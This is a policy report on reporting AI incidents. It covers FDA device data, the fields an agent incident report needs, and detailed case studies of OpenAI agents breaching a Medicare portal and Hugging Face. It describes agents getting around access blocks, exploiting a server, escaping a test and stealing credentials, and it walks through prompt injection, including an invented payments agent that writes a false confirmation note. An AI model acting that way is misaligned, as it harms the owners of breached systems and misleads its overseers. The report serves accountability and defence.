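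Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined how well this system works for AI. They linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database, to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared for sale. All of the reports concern products on the market, not tests, and 857 were of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths.

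Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. A bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes has 319, mostly for naming the wrong microbe, and DarioHealth's consumer blood glucose monitor has 275. The four largest product categories in Babic and colleagues' table account for 776 reports, or 82%, which does not fit their statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98%.

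As with the crash reports, a high count may only reflect heavy use or a manufacturer that is careful about reporting. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, which would place it among the safest products by count, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither patient was seriously harmed, but a patient could die if it happened again.

Many of the reports are also incomplete:

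| Field | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in device reports generally |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The AI in these devices may not be the cause of the difference. More than a quarter of the sample concerns a home glucose monitor, and customers who report a wrong reading do not always answer follow-up questions. In one case the manufacturer noted that the user had refused to help troubleshoot. But even for ordinary devices, nine in ten reports lack the location, so a field on a well-established form can still be nearly useless.

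The categories can also mislead. The files on both reported deaths indicate no link to the device. One of the injuries involved a patient whose heart scan had wrongly come back clear, and the manufacturer traced the error to an analyst, not the software. Anyone who counted the categories without reading the descriptions would get all three wrong. The FDA data can also be coded by type of problem, but *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that only one of the 27 top-level codes refers specifically to software, and it covers conventional programs and AI together.

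### Failures that no single report can reveal

Better data entry would fix some of these problems. Others arise because the form describes one event involving one patient, and some AI failures show up only across many patients.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 have it. No individual result is clearly wrong, because even if the device were accurate, about 20 of the 100 patients would be healthy. Assuming the cases are independent, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so chance alone would rarely push that number above 28. The actual number is 70, so the device is plainly faulty. But a doctor who sees only one of the healthy patients can't tell that the device is faulty, and so has nothing to report.

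The study identifies three kinds of failure that the form cannot capture:

- *Concept drift* is a change in the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the outcome. A triage tool developed for general admissions may give poor advice in intensive care, where the same signs can mean something different.
- *Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of patients. A glucose monitor trained on obese younger men may work less well for older men who are not obese.
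- *Instability* means that similar patients get very different results. A skin-cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it may give more false alarms for pale patients.

Doctors may also stop using a tool because its advice is poor. They are unlikely to report this as a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the FDA may never find out.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the device, and that they compare results for similar patients and for different groups. This would reveal problems that single reports miss, although Babic and colleagues concede that the mix of patients can change without the manufacturer knowing. The hospital is more likely to know, because it has the patients' records and eventually learns who was ill. It would make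 sense to require some of these figures from operators such as hospitals too.

The same reasoning applies to agents. If an agent opens the wrong file once in every 10,000 sessions, a single case looks like a minor slip. If an update raises the rate to once in 500, the operator has a serious problem that it will notice only if it counts the cases.

### What a report on an agent needs

An agent also leaves much more evidence than a glucose monitor, though someone has to save it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. The first is how the developer built the system, including its training and standing instructions. The second is the situation the agent faced, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text. The third is what the agent did wrong at the time, such as overlooking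 a warning or misreading a request. These groups can overlap, and one incident often involves all three.

Working out which of them apply takes information that none of the forms above specifically requires. Ezell and colleagues separate what a report should include from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it:

| Information | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
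|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts, without personal data | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, with times |
| Version | Exact model and system version, and settings needed to repeat the run | Records of changes to the training and software |
| Instructions | Extracts that reveal nothing sensitive | The user's request and the developer's standing instructions in full |
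| Tools | Name, version and what each tool let the agent do | Each action, the tool's response and any errors |
| Permissions | Which tools needed a login, key or payment details | Who gave the agent access, or how it obtained access itself |

Permissions are especially important to report because they limit the damage an agent can do. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unrequested changes and left the computer unusable. Naming only the model would not have explained this, because the same model could not have done it without that access.

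Logs can also help investigators distinguish between explanations that call for different fixes. In 2025 researchers discovered EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant already on the market. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant disclose private data. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had identified it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first problem would call for separating the user's requests more clearly from other text, but that might not fix the second.

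The log may include the agent's reasoning, the text that a model produces while working out what to do. This text can contain a mistaken assumption or an explicit plan to cheat, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

The main practical obstacle is that companies delete logs. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. An operator that discovers an incident 45 days after it happened may therefore find the best evidence gone. The EU's Code requires companies to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but this will not recover logs deleted before anyone noticed the incident.

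Keeping all logs forever would create a different risk, because they contain private messages and business secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending it when an investigation begins. They would also keep logs longer for agents with riskier tasks or tools, such as agents that can spend money. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the operator has to identify the risky agents in advance.

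The developer's logs may not be enough if the developer's systems failed. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), companies that provide tools can keep logs too, and combining records from several sources may help explain incidents involving more than one agent. A bank or an email service has its own record of what an agent did, and the agent usually cannot edit that record.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models make it harder to bring these records together. The safety chapter of the Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of models rather than of complete AI systems, and the tools and permissions often belong to the operator. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that companies that sign the Code must give users, outside parties and developers who build on their models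 a clear way to report incidents. If providers accepted logs and tool settings as well as complaints through that channel, they could include them in their own reports.

### When several systems share the cause

These fields all help explain what one agent did. The Tech Policy Press article on the EU's high-risk draft, whose authors include two staff members of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that this focus is too narrow. One of its examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without an agreement between the sellers. Another is the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes.

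The article also argues that the draft could miss incidents made up of many small events. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that state-linked hackers had used its model in a cyberattack by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless. No single task would clearly have been reportable under the draft, even though the attack as a whole was serious.

The Commission's guidance partly answers the first criticism. Under its causation test, an AI system's malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, even if it is not the only cause. Suppose one agent issues a wrong order and a second agent carries it out. If either had worked properly, there would have been no harm, so both malfunctions count as causes.

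The test is less helpful when no single system makes a difference. If 20 pricing algorithms raise the price of fuel and removing any one of them would leave the price the same, each provider can truthfully claim that the increase would have happened without its product. No provider would then have to report the increase they caused together. The guidance could also count a system that contributed substantially to a joint effect.

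The Code lets providers of general-purpose models group similar incidents in one report, as long as they meet the deadline for the earliest. Each event must first qualify as a serious incident, so this would not help with an incident made up of a hundred tasks that each look harmless.

The high-risk form would be easy to improve. The OECD defines an incident as something that "one or more AI systems" can cause, and its framework includes a question about whether interaction between systems played a part. The European Commission says in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) that it wants to align with that framework, so it could add the same question to the form. The critics also want a route for reports from outsiders. The Commission's confidential channels only partly meet this need, because an outsider who notices two systems interacting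 badly may not suspect a breach of the law.

### One incident in three reports

This invented case shows how the stages and the agent-specific fields could work together. A housing association uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can read the invoice mailbox, edit supplier records and prepare payments. A second AI system, from another provider, checks the payments and releases any below €10,000. Both are products in ordinary use.

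On Wednesday morning a lift-maintenance company phones to ask why it hasn't been paid. The association follows the NIS 2 reporting timetable and marks each statement as observed, inferred or reported by an AI system. Sidhu and colleagues' labels (known, estimated and unknown) would show how certain a statement is, but not whether it came from the AI system.

| Report | Statement | Basis | Source |
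|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice, 24 hours | Fourteen payments totalling €118,000 went to an account that does not belong to the lift company | Observed | Bank records and the lift company |
| Early notice | The agent changed the lift company's bank details at 02:10 on Monday | Observed | Change log of the accounts database |
| Early notice | Something in the invoice mailbox prompted the change | Inferred | The agent was reading the mailbox at the time |
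| Early notice | The agent confirmed the new details with the lift company by phone | AI's account | The agent's note on the supplier record |
| Interim report, 72 hours | An invoice that arrived on Sunday contained hidden text with instructions to change the details | Observed | Copy on the mail server |
| Interim report | The agent had no means of making a phone call | Observed | List of the agent's tools |
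| Interim report | The agent's note about the call is false | Inferred | List of tools, and the lift company's denial |
| Interim report | The checking system released the payments because the note confirmed the new details | AI's account | The checking system's stated reason |
| Final report, one month later | With the hidden text, the agent changed the details in 17 of 20 repeat runs, and without it in none | Observed | Tests on the same version |
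| Final report | Without the note, the checking system held all 14 payments | Observed | Tests on the same version |
| Final report | The hidden text led to the change, and the false note got the payments past the check | Inferred | Both sets of tests |
| Final report | The agent wrote the note because the record had a box for how it had confirmed the details | AI's account | The agent's reasoning log |

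The early notice leaves several questions open, including whether the agent changed any other supplier's details, but it is enough for the bank to try to recover the money and for the agent's provider to warn other customers. The association should include the agent's version number and state that it copied the logs and settings before withdrawing the agent's permission to edit bank details.

The label on the phone call matters most at this stage. If the association had reported the call as a fact, the police might have started looking for an accomplice at the lift company. By the third day, the list of tools shows that the agent could not have phoned anyone. Without a field for tools, the false note might have gone uncorrected until somebody thought to ask the lift company about the call.

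The checking system's explanation also begins as an AI's account, but here the tests support it. The tests are possible only because the association kept the original email and knew exactly which versions had been running. If either provider had updated its software on Thursday and discarded the old version, the final report would have had to rely on the two systems' explanations.

The loss would not have happened without both systems. The agent's provider could explain the hidden text but not why the payments went through, and the checking system's provider would know about the note but not that an email had led to it. If each filed its own report, an official would need to connect them. The EU's high-risk draft has fields for the authority's reference number and for other reports on the same incident, which would help if the two providers knew about each other. Here, only the association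 can see what happened in both systems.

Even the final report leaves the reason for the false note uncertain. The agent's explanation is plausible, and the association could test it by removing the box and repeating the run. If the agent then stopped writing false notes, its explanation would be more credible, though it might still have had another reason. The association can require a member of staff to phone the supplier whenever bank details change, even before it knows why the agent wrote the note.

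## OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI informed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, and the public found out two weeks later. The intrusion seems to have done little harm, but it is unusually well documented. On 23 November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline. The messages show delays at the company and inside the government.

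The incident happened during testing, but the agent broke into a live website. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products.

### What the agent reached

OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which researchers use for aggregated figures. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks.

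OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had discovered that the server would run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent had read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. Services Australia also found that the agent had written files to an internal server.

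OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Services Australia reviewed its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out that the portal doesn't hold medical records, which is the best reason to believe that none leaked. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation was still under way.

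The agent may also have visited three other government sites. Some reports count these visits as breaches. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, for example, refers to access to data from "three other systems". But Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent had obtained only public information there and that the visits appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The visit to the Institute of Health and Welfare was not entirely normal, though, because the agent tried to get non-public data there. An alert about this near miss, which happened shortly before the Medicare break-in, might have given somebody the chance to stop the agent.

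### Where the time went

From the break-in to the public announcement took 97 days in Australian time, in which the break-in happened early on 19 June.

| Interval | Length | Part of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Detection by OpenAI |
| 12 August to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | Recognition and decision at OpenAI |
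| Email arrives at 2.42 am on 10 September, staff read it at 2.12 pm on 11 September | 35.5 hours | Delivery to Services Australia |
| 11 September to confirmation of the weakness on 15 September | 4 days | Recognition at Services Australia |
| Notice to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September | Same day | Decision and delivery to ASD |
| 15 September to notice to the prime minister's office on 19 September | 4 days | Decision and delivery within government |
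| 19 September to the public announcement on 24 September | 5 days | Decision to publish |

More than half of the time passed before OpenAI detected the intrusion. OpenAI found it during a retrospective search of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its monitoring in June had evidently not alerted anyone to the intrusion. Without the July attack, the search might have come much later or not at all.

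Services Australia also appears to have missed the intrusion, although it has a 24-hour security operations centre. It learned of the break-in only from OpenAI, although there was evidence on its own servers.

The 29 days that followed are harder to divide between recognising the incident and deciding how to report it, because OpenAI has not published the relevant dates. It told ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", which would make the delay mostly one of recognition. However, its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so it already knew at least that something had happened at the portal. Some of the remaining time probably went on deciding whom to tell and what to say.

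The email then went to a Services Australia address for security tip-offs from the public. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that staff check this inbox only once a day. This doesn't fully explain the delay, since daily checks at a fixed time would have found the email within 24 hours.

OpenAI's choice of address is partly defensible, because organisations set up inboxes like this for outsiders to report security holes, and OpenAI was reporting one. But most people who write to such an address have found a weakness without exploiting it, while OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already exploited one. The first sentence of its description, which said the model "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, could easily pass for an ordinary bug report. Services Australia initially classed the incident as low in impact.

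The company also had better contacts. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* puts the meeting about a week before the email. Altman may not have known about the intrusion, but his security team did and could have reached the Australian cabinet with one phone call.

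### Delays inside the government

Services Australia's staff began reviewing the email's claims on Friday 11 September and started technical checks on Monday. By Tuesday they had confirmed the weakness with the help of penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find faults. The staff told ASD at 5.26 pm that day and took the portal offline at 6 pm. By then, the server had been open to the same attack for at least 88 days, including 34 after OpenAI documented it.

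News of the incident took longer to reach the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests AI models. Garrett McDonald, the security chief at Services Australia, briefed the minister's advisers on Thursday 17 September at a meeting planned as a regular catch-up. On Saturday one of the minister's staff texted him to ask whether anyone had contacted the institute. He replied that the first priority had been to verify and fix the problem. The staff member suggested telling the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute contacted him soon afterwards, nine days after OpenAI's email.

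McDonald's priorities were reasonable for a cyberattack. But the institute might have asked questions that a cybersecurity team would not think of, such as whether OpenAI was still running the same model with the same tools. Taking the portal offline protected only that website, and others were still at risk if OpenAI hadn't fixed the cause of the agent's behaviour.

In its first email, OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security teams. ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September and then helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for 22 September, 12 days after the offer.

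The government also wanted some control over publication. On 18 September McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to make anything public "without mutual agreement". A short delay can protect other systems with the same fault, and the agency set up a team that day to repair the portal's code. A veto over publication is more worrying, because the owner of a breached website also has reasons to keep quiet. Albanese announced the incident at a press conference in New York on 24 September Australian time.

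A federal audit gives some reason to doubt that Services Australia would always report quickly on its own. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 cases, or 71%, it took 50 or more days to do so after becoming aware of the breach. OpenAI took 29 days, though the comparison isn't quite fair because many of the agency's breaches involved customers who had given their details to impostors, and the agency had to work out whose data was affected. Still, the delays show that a legal duty doesn't guarantee a prompt report. The agency's own auditors had found in 2023 that it was missing the 30-day statutory limit for assessing a breach.

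### Investigate first or notify first

Albanese complained to Altman about the delay, which he called "way too long", and about the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI initially defended the delay as time spent checking facts. Altman later accepted that the company had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's. This leaves open how much a company should check before telling a system's owner that the company's agent may have broken in.

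A company that investigates before reporting an incident can send a more useful notice. OpenAI's email described how the agent got in and what it had read, and gave some assurance about patient records. If OpenAI had written on 12 August only that a model might have run commands on a Medicare server, ministers would have had to consider a leak of medical data from an agency that holds records on 27.5 million people, and they might have alarmed the public unnecessarily.

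False alarms also take up other people's time. Analysts worked on OpenAI's notice overnight, penetration testers and several executives also spent time on it, and researchers lost access to the portal. That was worthwhile because the intrusion was real, but a company that searches billions of runs will find many that only look suspicious. If it sent a notice about each one, agencies would soon start ignoring its emails.

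The owner of a system is often better placed than the AI's operator to check a suspected weakness. Services Australia confirmed the weakness four days after it read the email, with a weekend in between, while OpenAI had spent at least 29 days on the incident. The agency had the server, its logs and permission to test it. OpenAI had only its agent's records, and it could hardly break in again to see whether the method still worked. However, the agency also started with a precise description, and would have needed longer to check a vaguer one.

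The owner can also act before anyone is certain, for instance by taking a little-used website offline. Until the owner is told, others who find the weakness can exploit it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said in November that AI had cut the typical time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. His figure may not apply to an obscure fault in an old statistics site, which perhaps nobody else had noticed. But if the real figure is anywhere near 10 hours, a month of checking is hard to justify.

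Let *p* be the probability that the company's suspicion is correct, *D* the loss that an earlier notice would prevent if it is, and *F* the loss a false alarm would cause. The company should notify immediately if *p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently if *p* > *F* ÷ (*D* + *F*).

Suppose checking a false alarm costs the recipient A$20,000 in staff time, and a month's delay over a real intrusion would cost it A$480,000 on average. The threshold is 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 480,000), or 4%. If the delay would cost only A$20,000, because the server holds nothing valuable and isn't connected to anything else, the threshold rises to 50%.

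Now suppose a search finds 200 suspicious cases, of which 20 are real. Each has a 10% chance of being real, well above the 4% threshold. Notifying all 200 owners immediately costs A$3.6 million in false alarms and saves A$9.6 million. The advantage would shrink if the false alarms made owners slower to respond to the real ones. These numbers are invented, but the threshold stays low whenever a delay costs much more than a check.

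A company deciding for itself will probably set a higher threshold than this. A delay mostly harms the owner, while a report embarrasses the company, especially if it is correct. A correct report may also expose the company to prosecution, since Marles said that the intrusion raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The company's lawyers will want to know what the agent did before they approve an email describing it, which gives even a well-meaning company another reason to keep investigating.

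The two approaches can be combined in a staged report. On 12 August OpenAI could have sent the server's address, the time of the access and the suspected way in, and stated that it did not yet know what the agent had read. It could then have sent the details about files on 10 September. If Services Australia had taken the same time to respond as it did, the portal would have been offline by about 18 August, four weeks earlier than it was. In such an early notice, OpenAI would make no claim about patient records that it might later have to correct.

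Staged reporting would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the intrusion. The 7-1-7 rule from public health allows seven days for detection and one for notification. It would have required a notice by 27 June, 75 days before the actual one.

### The rules OpenAI set itself

On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing incidents and published six cases, which did not include the Medicare intrusion. The minister's staff noticed the announcement and worried that OpenAI might publish the Medicare case next. One staff member, citing news reports in an email quoted by Information Age, wrote that OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that needed a minor investigation within 12.

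If OpenAI had applied these targets from 12 August, the public would have heard about the Medicare intrusion by 20 August under the six-day target or 28 August under the 12-day one. Both dates fall before OpenAI told Services Australia. OpenAI would therefore have had to notify the agency earlier too, or the public would have learned about an open weakness before the people who could close it.

The targets apply to publication, so they don't by themselves set a deadline for OpenAI to contact a victim. On 25 September, the day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI set out criteria for notifying third parties, but these did not create a legal duty. In October OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notification was still at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law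 requiring them to report data breaches by their agents.

OpenAI's discretion begins when it classifies a case, because whether an incident is ready for disclosure or needs a minor investigation depends on how much the company wants to know before it publishes. The staff member could not tell which description fitted the Medicare intrusion and asked McDonald to find out. A 29-day investigation doesn't sound minor. If it was major, neither of the two targets in the email would have applied, even though major investigations are likely to concern the most serious incidents.

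Six business days is a demanding target if the count starts at the first suspicious log entry, but if it starts only when the company decides that a case is ready, the company can take as long as it likes to decide and still meet the target. OpenAI could remove most of this doubt by publishing three dates for each incident: when it found the first sign, when it classified the case and when it notified the victim. Outsiders could then see how long it had waited, even if it kept the technical details secret.

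OpenAI's procedure also lets staff appeal. This could help an engineer who thinks colleagues have underrated an incident and would rather not go to a regulator. But an appeal depends on an employee knowing about the case and being willing to object. The owner of the affected website has no comparable remedy, because it usually doesn't know there is a decision to challenge.

### What Australia has proposed

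On 10 November Albanese released 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and said the government accepted all of them. Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reports could cover matters "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents".

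The review recommends only that the government "consider" a reporting law, so the government can accept the recommendation in full and still decide against one. Several headlines that day announced mandatory reporting as if it were settled, and Albanese described the recommendations as including it, but EconoTimes noted that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Ministers went further than the review and promised legislation under which a new regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

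None of the measures aimed at AI companies was law when the government announced them:

| Measure | Position after the November announcement |
|---|---|
| Duty to report AI incidents | Proposed, with a bill planned for 2027 |
| Deadline for reports | Not announced |
| How companies should notify the government | Promised in national AI standards due by the end of 2026 |
| Protection for companies that report on time | Expected, without details |
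| AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties | Announced, but not yet established |
| Independent assessment of models by the AI Safety Institute | Proposed |
| Criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | Agencies to consider options |

UA.News, citing the Guardian, lists six obligations that the government is considering for AI companies. Besides prompt notification, companies would have to maintain safety controls throughout development and use, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent assessments, publish their safety frameworks, and respond to updates to the rules. Covering development is important because the Medicare intrusion involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a law limited to products on sale in Australia would not have covered it.

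The recommendation's wording is much broader than the reporting triggers in Europe or the American states. The Medicare intrusion would be an "agentic cyber incident" on any ordinary reading, and OpenAI found it while searching for misaligned activity.

"Misaligned behaviour" might be too broad, because it could cover trivial errors. The bill could require individual reports only for unauthorised access to somebody else's computer, and regular counts of less serious cases.

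In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues that companies should regularly update the government on their evaluations, and that those evaluations should examine how agents complete a task as well as whether they succeed. Regular updates don't depend on a company deciding that a particular event is serious. In this case, they might have prompted OpenAI to check how the agent got its figures on skin medicines, and so find the intrusion before August.

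As in the American states, much will depend on what starts the reporting period. If the limit were 72 hours from a reasonable suspicion, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August, 26 days before it did. If the period started only once the company had validated the facts, OpenAI could argue that it complied, because it spent those 29 days on validation. As of 10 November, the government had not said which approach it preferred.

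### Protection and punishment

Under the review, officials are also to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Burke argued that the law should change because nobody should be able to claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Companies have a reason not to report an escaped agent, because the report could become evidence in such a prosecution. Australia would apparently address this by giving companies that report in time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. It is unclear whether this would cover criminal penalties or only the regulator's. Protection from the regulator's penalties alone would do little for a company facing a criminal charge.

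The protection should also depend on how well a company detects intrusions. Suppose one company finds an intrusion on the day it happens and reports it four days later, while another finds one after three months and reports it the next day. If companies must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of an intrusion, only the second qualifies for protection, even though the first company's victim heard almost three months sooner. Parliament could avoid this by protecting only companies that can show they had adequate monitoring, or by reducing the protection the longer after an intrusion it is reported.

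OpenAI seems unlikely to face punishment for the June intrusion. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then, Prime Minister Albanese had described the break-in on television, and a taskforce had been asked to consider whether it was an offence. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has decided the point. Australia prohibits computer intrusions, and several local AI experts have called for a prosecution. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

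### What the government can fix without a new law

Several of the recommendations address the government's own weaknesses, proposing AI training for agency staff, stronger basic defences and fewer systems reachable from the internet. The minister has also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans are to report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

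The government could also publish a contact point for AI companies and staff it day and night. Officials there could pass a notice to the affected agency, ASD and the AI Safety Institute at the same time. In the Medicare case, this would have cut delivery time by about a day and a half and brought the institute in nine days earlier. A company that wrote to a general mailbox could also no longer claim that it had nowhere better to send its notice.

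Staff at that contact point would need to understand what the company was describing. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the government would find people able to test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents, and how anyone would know they were capable. The officials who handled the Medicare email were competent at cybersecurity and quickly confirmed the weakness. But a briefing on 18 September described the incident as having low impact and no regulatory implications, and less than two months later ministers were citing it as a reason for a new regulator.

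The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it examined these delays. Albanese suggested that the findings were withheld for national security reasons. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with several agencies, including Services Australia and ASD, so some of the bodies that handled OpenAI's notice also helped assess the government's handling of it. Most of what the public knows about the days between 10 and 19 September comes from documents that Senator Fatima Payman requested.

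Singapore and Australia both supported an international call on 21 September for control of the most advanced AI models. Singapore has also asked for immediate notice of AI incidents. A request is quicker to make than a law, but a company can decline it without penalty. "Immediate" also needs a defined starting point, because otherwise OpenAI could say that it told Australia immediately after it finished checking.

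## Incidents found by victims, outside researchers and later review

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion itself, but only because it was searching old records after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had noticed that attack before OpenAI did. Outside researchers later discovered that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki. All of these agents were in training or testing, not in products on sale, but they reached live websites.

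| Incident (2026) | Who noticed first | Who identified the agents' owner | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI, by comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Hugging Face told the public, and four days later OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents they were |
| German wiki, May to July | The wiki's moderator, who treated the posts as spam | Outside researchers | The researchers told the public |
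| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, by August | OpenAI | OpenAI told Services Australia |
| Three incidents at Anthropic, the earliest in April | Anthropic, in a review that began in July | Anthropic | Anthropic told the European Commission before the public knew |

### Hugging Face finds an intruder

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an intruder had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. The intrusion came from AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, run with some safeguards switched off. Nobody had ordered the attack, but Hugging Face did not know this at the time. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion and that the company did not know which model they ran on. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an unrestricted model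 that anyone can download. Both guesses implied a human attacker, and Hugging Face reported the incident to the police.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to pick out suspicious signals, detected the intrusion. The company then needed AI to read a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A smaller victim might not have had the hardware or staff to do this.

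The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

### OpenAI makes the connection

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, when neither company knew that OpenAI was responsible for the attack. It had read the announcement and wanted to know whether its own data had been exposed. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates this contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates it to 16 July.

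On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research servers, where agents had been gaining control of one system after another. According to the technical report, this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login credentials in files that the agents had stored on another company's service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two that its intruder had stolen, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

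OpenAI recognised the agents as its own nine days after they entered Hugging Face's main systems and a week after their last known action there. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Nearly all of the delay came from detecting the incident and recognising the agents, since OpenAI was quick to decide to report and to send the report.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public notice that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the attack on OpenAI's own servers, but the sentence directly follows an example of how the models got into Hugging Face, so readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had discovered that intrusion too.

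### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The technical report describes three occasions on which staff saw something wrong:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging messages on a board they had improvised on an internal server, and reaching the internet without permission | The report gives no immediate response |
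| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during a hacking test | Traced it to the test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the internal server and taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and restricted their access |

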